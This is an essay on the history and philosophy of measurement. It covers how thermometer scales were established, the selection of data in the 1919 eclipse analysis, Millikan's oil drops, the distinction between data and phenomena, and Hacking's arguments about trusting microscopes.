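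Boiling water was a popular choice of fixed point, but its temperature varies. Air pressure affects it, which was easy to allow for, but so does the way the water boils. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc suspected that dissolved air was making water bubble before it truly boiled, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. The airless water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. By 1869 another experimenter had heated liquid water to 200 °C. The container also mattered. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found in 1812 that water boiled at 100 °C in a metal vessel and at about 101.2 °C in a glass one.

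The solution was to measure the steam instead of the water. Henry Cavendish, who chaired a Royal Society committee on thermometers in 1776, recommended holding the thermometer above the water in a closed vessel. In 1842 François Marcet confirmed that when water boiled at over 105 °C, the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100. Nobody could yet properly explain the difference. In the 1880s John Aitken discovered that steam would cool below its supposed fixed point without condensing if the air contained no dust. The steam point had been steady only because ordinary air contains dust, just as ordinary water boils near 100 °C because it contains air.

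Chang regards this as luck, but it was useful, because dust and dissolved air affect boiling whatever anyone believes about it. Physicists could all use the same steam point while they argued for decades over whether bubbles started from trapped gas, rough surfaces or solid particles.

### De Luc's mixtures

Two fixed points do not determine how to mark the scale between them. De Luc thought he could work this out by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at 0° and 100°, mixed in an insulated vessel, must come to 50°, and that a good thermometer would therefore read 50° in the mixture. He published his results in 1772, on a scale that ran from 0 to 80. Converted to a hundred degrees, his mercury thermometer read 48.3 in the mixture, olive oil 47.3, alcohol 42.1 and water 24. Mercury was the closest, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

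But De Luc had only replaced an assumption about mercury with one about water, that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. The calorists, who thought that heat was a material substance called caloric, had reasons to doubt this. John Dalton pointed out in 1808 that hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed. On his theory, the shrunken water had less room for caloric, so the mixture should be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, who held a different caloric theory, thought that some of the heat a body absorbs expands it without warming it, and that more heat goes into expansion at low temperatures, so he expected the mixture to be cooler than De Luc had calculated.

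To settle the matter, someone would have had to measure how much heat water absorbs at different temperatures, which requires a thermometer. De Luc was nearly right, since the heat needed to warm water by one degree varies by only about one per cent between freezing and boiling, but he, Dalton and Haüy had no way of knowing this.

Other calorists hoped that gases would provide a correct temperature scale. In 1802, Gay-Lussac and Dalton both found that all gases expand by about the same fraction when heated. Many concluded that the particles of a gas are too far apart to attract one another, so heat alone governs its expansion. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the uniform expansion of gases from assumptions about the forces between particles of caloric, but nobody could check those assumptions. Chang objects that the volume of a gas could depend on temperature alone without rising in proportion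 to it.

### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agree with one another when the maker changes something that ought not to matter, a more modest question than which fluid expands evenly. Chang calls this requirement of agreement "comparability". If a type of thermometer gives two different readings in the same conditions, they cannot both be the true temperature.

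Mercury failed. Glass also expands when heated, and different kinds of glass expand differently, so two mercury thermometers that agreed at 0° and 100° drifted apart at higher temperatures. Regnault compared several of them with an air thermometer:

| Air | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
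| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Air thermometers agreed with each other much better. Regnault's kept the air at a fixed volume and measured temperature by its pressure. In two of these instruments, the air had different pressures at the melting point of ice, 763 and 583 millimetres of mercury. When he heated them together to about 340°, their readings never differed by more than 0.3°.

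The test relies on one general assumption, that a real physical property cannot have two values at once in the same situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value. Dalton's followers and Haüy's could both accept it, so Regnault had found common ground between theories of heat that disagreed about De Luc's mixtures. He did use mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to correct for the air in its thin connecting tubes. This looks circular, since he had just discredited them, but the tubes held little air and mercury was not far wrong at the tubes' temperatures. Above all, Regnault judged the instruments by whether their final readings agreed, and a bad correction would probably have made them disagree.

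Passing the test does not show that air expands evenly. If two air thermometers always agree, they will still agree after we square each reading and divide by 100. This changes 50 to 25 and 80 to 64 but leaves 0 and 100 the same, so the degrees are now spaced differently. Regnault's test cannot show which numbering is correct. If air departs from even expansion in the same way at every pressure, every air thermometer will have the same error and the test will not detect it.

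Regnault also couldn't be sure that he had varied everything that mattered. Granados Mateo notes in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, a recent overview of Chang's book, that an experimenter can always think of something else to change and at some point has to judge that he has done enough. Regnault also tried other gases. Sulphur dioxide differed from air by nearly 3° at about 320°, but hydrogen and carbon dioxide stayed within 0.2° of air. He attributed the smaller difference to experimental error and concluded that air, hydrogen and carbon dioxide would work equally well.

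Thermometers filled with different gases do not quite agree. *High Temperatures*, an early twentieth-century handbook, reports that Pierre Chappuis later compared gas thermometers far more precisely at the international bureau of weights and measures near Paris. Between the two fixed points, the nitrogen thermometer read about a hundredth of a degree higher than the hydrogen one, and up to six hundredths higher than the carbon dioxide one. The differences were small but systematic, so metrologists had to choose a gas, and they chose hydrogen.

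### Thomson's absolute scale

William Thomson's *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848) praised Regnault's work but called the air scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance, and he based one on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An engine produces work as heat passes through it from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on whether the engine uses steam or air. Thomson therefore proposed to define the degree so that a perfect engine would get the same work from a unit of heat for each one-degree drop, anywhere on the scale.

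Thomson used Regnault's data on steam to estimate how the new scale compared with the old. A reading of 50° on the air thermometer became 53.3°, and 200° became about 180°. But Carnot's theory required that all the heat entering an engine come out again, like water through a mill, and Thomson still thought it "probably impossible" to turn heat into work, until James Joule persuaded him that engines do so.

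In 1854 Thomson and Joule put forward a second definition. A perfect engine takes in heat *Q*₁ at one temperature and gives out a smaller amount, *Q*₂, at a lower one. The ratio of the two temperatures is then the ratio of the two amounts of heat:

*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂.

On this scale ice melts at about 273 and water boils at about 373, so a perfect engine working between them gives out 273 units of heat for every 373 it takes in, and turns the other 100 into work.

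Neither of Thomson's definitions depends on a particular substance, and both rank bodies in the same order of hotness. But they space the degrees differently, because equal differences on the first scale correspond to equal ratios on the second. Thomson preferred the second for its convenience. It also agreed very closely with the air thermometer that everyone already used, so adopting it respected the old standard in the way Chang describes.

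Nobody can build a perfect engine, but a thermometer containing an ideal gas, one that obeys simple laws exactly, would show Thomson's second temperature directly. He and Joule forced real gases through a porous plug from high pressure to low to find out how far they fall short of this ideal. An ideal gas would keep its temperature. Joule and Thomson's *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* (1862) reports measured cooling of 0.0176° for air and 0.0833° for carbon dioxide for each pound per square inch of pressure lost. They calculated from such measurements that the air thermometer was wrong by at most 0.04° between the fixed points, and by about 0.4° at 300°.

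### One round of correction

To measure the cooling, however, Joule and Thomson had needed a thermometer, and they had not yet corrected it. Physicists got round this by treating the uncorrected reading as nearly right, using it to work out a correction, and then starting again from the corrected value. *High Temperatures* gives a version of the calculation that goes back to Hugh Callendar. It describes air by the equation

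*pv* = *RT*(1 − *φ*),

where *p* is the pressure, *v* the volume, *R* a constant and *T* the absolute temperature. The small fraction *φ* is the amount by which air falls short of an ideal gas. Joule and Thomson's experiments on air give

*φ* = 0.001173 × (*p*/*p*₀) × (*T*₀/*T*)³,

where *p*₀ is atmospheric pressure and *T*₀ is the melting point of ice, here 273.1.

Suppose a thermometer that measures temperature by the volume of air at atmospheric pressure reads 200°. The correct value of *T* is unknown, so we use the reading and set *T* = 473.1. Then *φ* is 0.000226. Multiplying this by 473.1 shows that the air has the same volume as an ideal gas 0.1067° colder. The same calculation gives 0.3203° at the melting point of ice and 0.1716° at the boiling point of water.

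The shortfall shrinks as the air warms, so air expands slightly more than an ideal gas. Between the fixed points it expands as much as an ideal gas would over 100 + 0.3203 − 0.1716 = 100.1487 degrees, and the thermometer's maker has labelled this expansion 100. Between 0° and a true 200° it expands as much as an ideal gas would over 200 + 0.3203 − 0.1067 = 200.2136 degrees. The thermometer will therefore read

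100 × 200.2136/100.1487 = 199.916.

It reads 0.084° too low, which is the correction that the handbook prints. The original reading of 200° becomes 200.084°.

Starting again from 200.084° changes the answer by only about 0.00004°. A full second round would also mean going back to the porous-plug experiment with corrected thermometers, which would alter *φ* a little. Joule and Thomson stopped after one round, which Chang points out was not strictly enough. Someone had to show that the corrections keep shrinking for every gas, and that all the gases end up on the same scale.

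The handbook has some evidence that they do. If you work out the absolute temperature of melting ice from the uncorrected expansion of different gases, hydrogen gives 273.08 and carbon dioxide 268.47. After corrections from the porous-plug data, hydrogen gives 272.8, air 273.27 and nitrogen 273.2. Carbon dioxide gives 274.83 with one set of data and 273.48 with another. The modern figure is 273.15, so the corrections moved hydrogen slightly further from it. But carbon dioxide, which had been almost five degrees too low, was now less than two degrees too high with the first set of data and less than half a degree too high with the second. By 1908 several physicists using more than one gas had got values between 273.11 and 273.17.

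Until May 2019, the kelvin, named after Thomson, was defined by setting the triple point of water, where ice, liquid and vapour exist together, at exactly 273.16 kelvins. The definition now fixes the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Metrologists chose that value from measurements made with the old kelvin, so that existing thermometers would still be right. They now have to measure the triple point, and may one day find that it differs slightly from 273.16 kelvins. Rudnyi (2025), in *The Problem of Coordination*, observes that in established physics, theory defines temperature and therefore what counts as measuring it. Regnault had no such theory and had to start from measurements.

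### Does agreement show that temperature is real?

All these people judged their thermometers by whether the readings were consistent. Some philosophers conclude that consistency is all that measurement can achieve. This is coherentism, the view that a standard is justified by how well it fits with the rest of what people know and do, not by an independent foundation. The NYU slides quote the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison with sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, with no dry dock.

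Chang's version allows for progress, since later thermometers are better than earlier ones by standards such as consistency and precision, but he denies that this means they are closer to the truth. He thinks an abstract concept such as absolute temperature has no pre-existing values. The NYU slides quote him as saying that the real values "only come into being" once someone has successfully tied the concept to physical procedures. Bas van Fraassen reaches a similar conclusion from the problem of nomic measurement. He argues that we could check our measured temperatures against the real ones only if we could view nature, theory and measurement each independently of the others, which nobody can do.

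The history gives coherentists some support. Regnault kept air thermometers and rejected those filled with sulphur dioxide. If scientists keep the instruments that agree and throw out the rest, the agreement among those they keep is unsurprising. Isaac discusses a modern example, the international time standard, which averages many atomic clocks and gives more weight to those that have stayed close to earlier averages.

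Isaac accepts all this history and still defends a limited realism. He first cites convergence, where methods with different theoretical assumptions give the same value. His second argument is about precision. Scientists can often rescue a classification by redrawing it, for example by deciding that some kinds of bubbling are not really boiling. But once they agree to use numbers, they cannot decide that 101.2 is the same as 100. Repeated readings will come closer together only if there is something stable to measure. He concludes that successful measurement is evidence of fixed points in the world, stable features that do not depend on our theories or interests.

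Regnault's results support him. Regnault could choose which thermometers to keep, but he could not force the agreement he found between two air thermometers at different pressures, which matched to within 0.3° at 340°. Mercury failed the same kind of test. The carbon dioxide figures are stronger evidence. The correction for carbon dioxide was based on how much the gas cools in a porous plug, and nobody adjusted it to match hydrogen. If the two gases were not measuring a common quantity, the correction could just as easily have moved their readings further apart.

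But Isaac also claims that the distances between fixed points are features of the world, and Thomson's two scales are a problem for this claim. The temperature halfway between melting ice and boiling water on one scale is not halfway on the other. Thermometers that followed the first scale could have been just as precise and agreed with each other just as well. A realist might answer that the second scale makes the laws of physics simpler. That is a good reason to use it, but a conventionalist would give the same reason. Chang seems to be right that people partly chose the spacing of the degrees. Once they had chosen it, they could not also choose the temperature at which gold melts or how far air departs from an ideal gas.

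Thermometers still supplied evidence about heat despite this element of choice. In 1798 Count Rumford had horses turn a blunt borer against a cannon in a box of cold water. After an hour his thermometer had risen by 47 degrees Fahrenheit, to 107, and after two and a half hours the water boiled. He argued that no material substance could keep flowing out of the metal without limit, so heat could not be caloric. Calorists had answers, and their theory survived for another half-century. But they had no need to dispute the thermometer, because De Luc, Dalton and Haüy disagreed over only a few degrees in the middle of the scale, too small a difference to cast doubt on the fact that Rumford had boiled water without a fire.

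## The 1919 eclipse: from photographic plates to a result

Regnault's air thermometers agreed closely but not perfectly, as almost any set of careful measurements does. Suppose a chemist melts five samples of lead and reads 326.9, 327.8, 327.1, 328.0 and 327.6 °C. The average is about 327.5, which matches none of her readings. A theory of how lead atoms hold together might explain why lead melts near that temperature, but not why her third reading was 327.1.

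In 1988 the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data from phenomena, using the melting point of lead as an example. Data are the individual readings an experiment yields. Phenomena are the stable facts that researchers infer from those readings, such as the melting point itself. Bogen and Woodward held that theories predict and explain phenomena rather than data.

If they are right, we should look for the influence of theory in how the chemist turns her readings into a melting point. She is more likely to go wrong there than in reading the thermometer, though Hanson and Kuhn worried about what a scientist sees. Suppose a sixth reading is 319, which would pull the average down to 326.1. If she finds a crack in the thermometer, she has a good reason to leave that reading out. If she leaves it out because her theory of lead requires 327.5, she is using the theory to select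 the evidence for it. Averaging also won't remove a systematic error, which pushes every reading the same way, as when a thermometer always reads two degrees too high.

Critics have accused the astronomers who photographed the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919 of selecting evidence to suit Albert Einstein's theory. The photographs made Einstein world famous, but one of the three telescopes gave a result that counted against his theory, and the astronomers set it aside.

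### Two predictions and three telescopes

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that starlight grazing the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), making the star appear slightly further from the Sun than it really is. In 1911, before he had finished the theory, Einstein had calculated half as much, 0.87 arcseconds. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, and Arthur Eddington, who directed the Cambridge observatory, called the smaller value "Newtonian". Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* defends the label because the German astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner had published a similar value in 1804 using only Newton's physics. A third possibility was that light would not bend at all.

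Astronomers could photograph stars so close to the Sun only during a total eclipse, and during the 1919 eclipse the Sun would be among unusually bright stars. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson, of Dyson's observatory at Greenwich, went to Sobral in Brazil with an astrographic telescope, designed to photograph a wide area of sky, and a smaller telescope with a 4-inch lens. Eddington and a clockmaker, Edwin Cottingham, took another astrographic lens to Príncipe, an island off West Africa.

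Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, explain how they got from the plates to a deflection. They compared each eclipse photograph with a photograph of the same stars at night, when the Sun was elsewhere. The shifts they were looking for were tiny. On the 4-inch plates, the star that should have moved most would have moved by about a fortieth of a millimetre if Einstein was right. Small differences between the two photographs could also make stars appear to move, so the astronomers had to separate these from the deflection. For the north–south direction they used the equation

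*D* = *dx* + *ey* + *f* + *αE*.

*D* is the measured shift of a star whose position on the plate is (*x*, *y*). The term *f* allows for the two plates not being lined up exactly, *d* for one being slightly rotated, and *e* for a difference in scale, which a change of focus might cause. The deflection at a fixed distance from the Sun is *α*, and *E* converts it into the shift expected for that star. Seven stars give seven equations with only four unknowns, so the astronomers could look for the values that fitted best.

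They needed some theory to calculate *E*, so they assumed that the deflection is inversely proportional to distance from the Sun's centre, which means a star twice as far away moves half as much. But the Newtonian and Einsteinian predictions agree on this and differ only in the size of *α*.

Eddington had a harder task on Príncipe, where cloud spoiled most of his 16 plates. Only two were good enough to use, with five stars on each. These were too few to determine both the scale and the deflection, so he worked out the scale from photographs of a different group of stars, taken at both Oxford and Príncipe. To work out how far each plate was rotated, he also had to allow for the east–west part of the deflection, whose size was in dispute. He assumed three-quarters of Einstein's value, midway between the two predictions. Because he then calculated how much this choice had affected his answer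 and subtracted 0.04 arcseconds to correct for it, his use of Einstein's theory in the analysis could not have produced the result.

The telescopes gave these results:

| Telescope | Plates used | Stars on each | Deflection at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Stated probable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 7 | 1.98 | 0.12 |
| Príncipe, astrographic | 2 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.30 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 6 to 12 | 0.93 | none given |

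If chance is the only source of error, a measurement has an even chance of falling within one probable error of the true value. The 4-inch result is more than nine probable errors above 0.87, so chance could hardly account for the difference. It is also about two probable errors above Einstein's value, but chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in five. The Príncipe result is closer to Einstein's value but is much weaker evidence against 0.87. If the true deflection were 0.87, chance alone would put a measurement this imprecise as far away as 1.61 about one time in ten.

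### The blurred plates

Davidson and Crommelin had doubts about the Sobral astrographic before anyone measured its plates. In a note written at three in the morning on 30 May, they recorded that they had developed four of the plates and found "a serious change of focus". They attributed the change to the Sun heating the mirror that fed light into the telescope, and wrote that it "seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates". The focus had been good on 27 May, and it was good again in July, when they took the comparison photographs without having adjusted the instrument.

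A blurred plate can still show roughly where a star is, but Dyson worried that the heat might also have changed the scale of the photographs. An increase in scale moves every star outwards, as a deflection does. The two effects can in principle be told apart, because a change of scale moves the outermost stars most and a deflection moves the innermost ones most. But with poor images it is easy to mistake some of one for the other.

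The astrographic plates, averaged together, gave

*α* + 0.243*e* = 0.0435,

in turns of the screw on the measuring machine. One turn was 12.3 arcseconds. When the astronomers estimated the change of scale from the same plates, they got *e* = 0.082. This leaves about 0.024 for *α*, which corresponds to a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. If they instead assumed that the heat had blurred the images without altering the scale, then *e* was only 0.020, the amount due to the Earth's atmosphere and motion. That leaves 0.039 for *α*, or 1.52 arcseconds. So the same photographs favoured Newton on one assumption about the mirror and Einstein on the other.

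More photographs would not have removed this uncertainty. The astronomers' 18 comparisons using these plates gave deflections from 0 to 1.91 arcseconds, averaging 0.86. With so many comparisons, chance errors largely cancelled, and Eddington put the probable error of the average below 0.1. But if the mirror had affected all the plates in the same way, the average would still be wrong. Dyson and colleagues printed the individual values and several ways of averaging them, including the one that gave 1.52. They gave the astrographic result little weight and concluded that the expeditions had confirmed Einstein's prediction.

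### Did Eddington choose the evidence?

In *Relativity and Eclipses* (1980), the philosophers of science John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the rejected plates were as good statistically as those the astronomers kept. They accused Eddington of overrating his own poor plates from Príncipe and playing down the unwelcome ones from Sobral. They also thought he was wrong to present the experiment as a choice between three possibilities: no bending, the half deflection and the full one.

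Eddington had a motive to favour general relativity. He was already convinced of it, and as a pacifist he hoped that a British confirmation of a German theory would help reconcile scientists after the war. But Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, found good evidence that Eddington did not make the decision to reject the astrographic plates. The Greenwich staff measured them under Dyson's direction, and the note rejecting them seems to be in Dyson's handwriting. Eddington's letter of 3 October shows that he learned the 4-inch result from Dyson by post. He wrote that he was glad of it "not only because of theory", since he had been unable to reconcile his own plates with the half deflection.

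Dyson was sceptical of relativity and told an American colleague that the result was contrary to his expectations. In his first draft he averaged the results from the two Sobral instruments and got 1.83, closer to Einstein's prediction than the 4-inch result alone. Eddington objected that the two results plainly disagreed and that he disliked combining them, "particularly because it makes the mean come so near the truth". He was so sure of Einstein's theory that he called its prediction "the truth", but he still argued against an average that brought the result closer to it.

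In 1978 astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the surviving Sobral plates, and Geoffrey Harvey published the results the following year. The 4-inch plates gave 1.90 arcseconds, with a standard error of 0.11, and the astrographic plates now gave 1.55, with a standard error of 0.34. (A standard error is about one and a half times a probable error.) Dyson's team had measured the astrographic plates only in the north–south direction, where the deflection was larger. The new team measured both directions, and Andrew Murray, who wrote their software, thought this made it much easier to separate the change of scale from the deflection.

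These astronomers also knew which answer to expect. The physicist Dennis Sciama had suggested in 1969 that eclipse results would have varied more if observers had not known what value they were "supposed" to find. But the new team measured the position of each star on each plate separately and had a computer make the comparison, so the person measuring would have had little chance to influence the result. The new astrographic figure is still weak, at only two standard errors above 0.87, but it shows that the original 0.93 was unreliable and supports Dyson's suspicion about the scale.

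Kennefick's defence is therefore convincing about Sobral but less complete about Príncipe, where Eddington measured and analysed the plates himself. Eddington admitted that he had first thought it too risky to take the scale from other photographs, and that he changed his mind after clouds left him with so little data. His reasons were respectable. The temperature on the island hardly varied, so the scale was unlikely to have changed. Knowing the scale also increased the difference between the two predictions on his plates from about 0.3 arcseconds, which poor images might hide, to about 0.6. He also left out a third plate that gave 2.90 with a probable error of 0.87, because it lacked a star he needed to determine the rotation. Even so, Kennefick accepts that someone less eager for a result might have discarded the Príncipe data altogether. The conclusion would still hold without them, because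 the 4-inch plates alone exclude the half deflection.

Earman and Glymour have a better point about the three possibilities. Ruling out 0.87 does not establish 1.75, since some other theory might predict 1.9 or 2.0. The astronomers considered one rival explanation, that gas around the Sun had bent the light, and calculated that the gas would have to be impossibly dense. But nobody could rule out theories that did not yet exist, so the eclipse was much stronger evidence against the Newtonian value than for Einstein's.

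Philosophers and astronomers still disagree about the case. In 2013 the philosopher Samuel Schindler wrote that Kennefick's arguments were "simply ineffective" against Earman and Glymour. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reanalysed the 1919 data in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* (2020) and concluded that Earman and Glymour's statistics were mistaken, not Dyson's.

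Few dispute the size of the deflection any longer. Dyson was not satisfied until American astronomers got a similar result at the eclipse of 1922. Since the 1970s, radio astronomers have confirmed Einstein's value precisely, without needing an eclipse. They measure how the Sun bends radio waves from quasars, very bright and distant objects, when the quasars pass behind it. The accepted value therefore no longer depends on Dyson's decision in 1919, although the later measurements cannot establish whether that decision was reasonable, because a biased researcher may still be right.

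### When to throw out a reading

Robert Millikan's measurements of the electron's charge are a clearer example of bad practice. On 16 April 1912 he was satisfied with his apparatus and wrote "Publish" beside the data for the second oil drop of the day. Then he calculated the charge from that drop, found that it disagreed with his other values, and wrote "Won't work". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he published neither the result nor a reason for leaving it out.

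Something may have been wrong with that drop, such as a speck of dust or a stray air current. To discard it responsibly, Millikan needed evidence of a fault other than the unwelcome result. The astronomers at Sobral had such evidence, because they saw that the stars were blurred before they knew what deflection the plates would give. They also published the values they rejected, so readers could disagree with the decision.

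A reason to distrust a reading can be sound even if someone thinks of it only after seeing the result, since people often look for a fault because a reading is odd. But they should be able to confirm the fault in some other way. Eddington suggested that the brighter stars on the Sobral astrographic plates must have been overexposed, making their centres hard to locate. Kennefick points out that it isn't clear whether Eddington ever checked this.

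Researchers can also bias a result without discarding anything, by looking for mistakes only until they get the answer they expect. For example, Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) reports that they stopped searching for systematic errors once their value agreed with their theory's prediction of 1. Because the measurement was important, others repeated it many times and eventually agreed on a value that contradicted the prediction.

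Millikan's assumption that electric charge comes in equal units was less dangerous than his selection of drops. He watched a charged oil drop move between two metal plates. In a steady electric field, the drop's speed changed in proportion to any charge it gained or lost. If charge comes in units, every jump in speed must be a whole multiple of some smallest jump; otherwise, the jumps can be any size. Millikan reported in 1911 that he had seen between 1,000 and 2,000 changes of charge, and that every one was a single fixed amount or a small multiple of it.

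Whatever Millikan assumed, he could not make the drops change speed in equal steps. An experimenter could also report the opposite, as Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist in Vienna, did when he claimed for years to have found charges smaller than Millikan's unit, though few of his colleagues came to believe him. Leaving out awkward drops probably made Millikan's value for the electron's charge look more precise than it was. It is much less likely to have created the pattern of equal units, since he would have had to hide every drop that broke it.

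### Objections to the distinction

Some philosophers doubt that researchers find phenomena in their data. James McAllister argued in the 1990s that any data set can be divided into a pattern and noise in countless ways. Researchers choose how much noise to tolerate, so on his view they also choose which pattern counts as the phenomenon. The astrographic plates seem to support him, since astronomers could describe the same shifts as a large change of scale with a small deflection or as a small change of scale with a large deflection.

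But the astronomers did not think that both descriptions were correct. They wanted to know what the mirror had done, and the plates contained further evidence about this in the direction that Dyson's team had not measured. Woodward makes a similar reply to McAllister, stressing that researchers need to know what caused their data, not just which patterns fit them. Researchers often know a lot about the noise too. In a light detector, some noise occurs because light arrives in separate particles, and some because of heat in the circuits. Cooling the detector reduces only the second kind. It would have no such effect if noise were just whatever an investigator had decided to ignore.

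Bruce Glymour (not the Glymour who wrote about the eclipse) raised another objection in 2000, that Bogen and Woodward had merely renamed a familiar idea from statistics. He argued that scientists infer the features of a population from a sample, and that talk of phenomena adds nothing to this. For many purposes he is right. A pollster who asks a thousand people how they will vote is estimating a fact about all voters, and doesn't need to call that fact a phenomenon.

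The eclipse shows why the statistical description is incomplete. The 16 astrographic plates were a reasonable sample of the photographs that this telescope would take with a heated mirror. Statistics could estimate the average deflection in all such photographs, but the astronomers wanted to know how much the Sun bends light. They could not work that out from the average without knowing how the heat had affected the telescope, and they could not have learned this from a larger sample.

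Schindler's objection is more serious for anyone who hopes to judge theories by experiment. Bogen and Woodward thought that researchers can usually establish a phenomenon without relying on the theory meant to explain it. Schindler replied that researchers often rely on theories at this step to decide what to look for and which data to trust, and he has used the eclipse as an example. The search for gravitational waves is a clearer case, because physicists use general relativity to calculate the shape of the signal they are trying to find.

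The usual reply is that a theory can suggest where to look without being the reason to believe what is found there. Without Einstein's theory, Dyson would not have sent anyone to Brazil, but the case for trusting the 4-inch plates rested on sharp images, clear weather and the agreement between seven stars measured in two directions, none of which depended on relativity. The reply works for the eclipse, though only because we can check the reasons the astronomers gave. Bogen and Woodward's distinction does not guarantee that researchers will keep the theory out of their decisions about which data to trust.

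Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher who studies how biologists share data, disputes another of Bogen and Woodward's claims, that data are tied to the experiment that produced them and only phenomena can be established in many different ways. She objects that people elsewhere can use data too, if someone labels and stores them for that purpose. She seems to be right, so Bogen and Woodward have to weaken their claim. They can still keep the distinction between data and phenomena, because a photograph of seven stars is not a deflection, wherever it is kept.

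The Sobral plates were still useful in 1978 because the observatory had kept them for almost sixty years and the 1920 paper recorded when and how Crommelin and Davidson had taken each one. Harvey's colleagues could therefore reach their own conclusion about the deflection instead of accepting or rejecting Dyson's. Nobody can do the same with Eddington's plates from Príncipe, which appear to be lost.

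## Microscopes: trusting an instrument before the theory is settled

Unlike the astronomers at Sobral with their telescopes, people used microscopes for about two hundred years without knowing how the instrument formed an image. They mistakenly thought it enlarged things by bending light, as a magnifying glass does. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe showed that the image depends on diffraction. Fine detail in a specimen scatters some of the light sideways, and the image forms when this scattered light recombines with the light that came straight through. A lens that misses the scattered light cannot show the detail, however much it magnifies.

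Abbe's discovery did not make people doubt what they had already seen through microscopes, as Hacking points out in *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983). It should have, if they had trusted microscopes because of their theory of how microscopes work. Hacking had heard a similar story about the field emission microscope, which makes pictures of large molecules. Its users first took the pictures for shadows, and they went on treating them as accurate after learning that diffraction produced them.

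Biologists had not always been so trusting. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, a founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory, because he thought people looking at blurred images each saw something different. As late as the 1860s, microscopists argued about whether the globules they saw in living material were real. The globules turned out to be artefacts, created by the instrument. Ian Hacking wanted to know how microscopists learned to tell artefacts from real structures even though they had the wrong theory of the microscope.

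### Dots in a blood platelet

Hacking took his main example from his first experience in a laboratory. An electron microscope, which sends a beam of electrons through the specimen, shows dark dots inside platelets, the tiny cell fragments that help blood to clot. Biologists called the dots dense bodies, which meant only that electrons did not pass through them easily. Hacking's teacher, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the dots were artefacts of the microscope.

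Skaer fixed slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, and photographed them with the electron microscope. He chose slices with striking arrangements of dots, added a fluorescent stain, and photographed them again with a fluorescence microscope, which records the light the stain gives off. The dots in a given square formed the same pattern in both photographs, and within five minutes of looking at them Skaer knew he had been wrong.

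Hacking called this reasoning an argument from coincidence. He thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated physical processes kept producing the same false pattern. The argument needs several assumptions, including that both photographs showed the same piece of platelet, which Skaer knew from the letters on the grid, and that the patterns matched too well for chance. If each photograph shows five dots in a square with 100 possible positions, there are about 75 million possible arrangements, so two unrelated patterns would hardly ever match.

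Finally, he had to assume that the two microscopes had no common fault that would put false dots in the same places. This assumption depends on physics, because we regard the two processes as unrelated on the basis of our theories of light and electrons. Franklin (1993), in *Experimental Questions*, raises this difficulty and thinks the argument survives it. He seems to be right, since these theories are not about platelets, just as Roush's claim about lenses is not about cells.

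But the argument rules out only errors introduced by the microscopes. Both microscopes were used on the same slices, so any clots caused by the chemicals used to prepare them would have appeared in both photographs. Hanson's *Patterns of Discovery* begins with a dispute of this kind. Two microbiologists look at a clump in a stained cell. One thinks it is a Golgi body, which is a part of the cell, and the other thinks it was produced by bad staining. They could not settle the matter by looking at the same slide through a second microscope.

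Biologists can answer this objection by changing the preparation too. The Cell Image Library, an online collection, has an electron micrograph of an unsliced platelet prepared without a fixative. It still shows the dense bodies, which are dark because they contain calcium. Biochemists have also found that dense bodies store serotonin and that some people whose platelets don't work properly lack them. Hacking thought that microscopes could never reveal everything about dense bodies and that biochemists would have to help.

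Hacking may have exaggerated how closely the patterns matched. A dense body is about 150 nanometres across, and an ordinary light microscope cannot separate things much less than 200 nanometres apart, so Skaer's fluorescence pictures would have shown blurred spots, with close neighbours merged into one. A rough match would still be hard to explain by chance, but it would be weaker evidence than the exact match Hacking describes.

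### The grid

Hacking based a second argument on the grid itself. Its manufacturer draws a large grid in ink, writes a letter in each square, shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but under almost any kind of microscope its squares and letters look just like those in the drawing. Hacking thought nobody could seriously doubt what the microscope showed in this case, because people had deliberately made the grid with that pattern.

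Hacking was arguing against Bas van Fraassen, who holds that accepting a theory means believing only what it claims about observable things. Van Fraassen counts Jupiter's moons as observable, since we could travel there and look, but not platelets, since we cannot shrink ourselves. Hacking answered that we can shrink the grid instead. Norton's *Experience generalized* objects that Hacking was wrong to ask whether we "see" through a microscope. In Norton's view, evidence gets its authority from an unbroken physical connection between a thing and its record, and a human eye need not be part of that connection.

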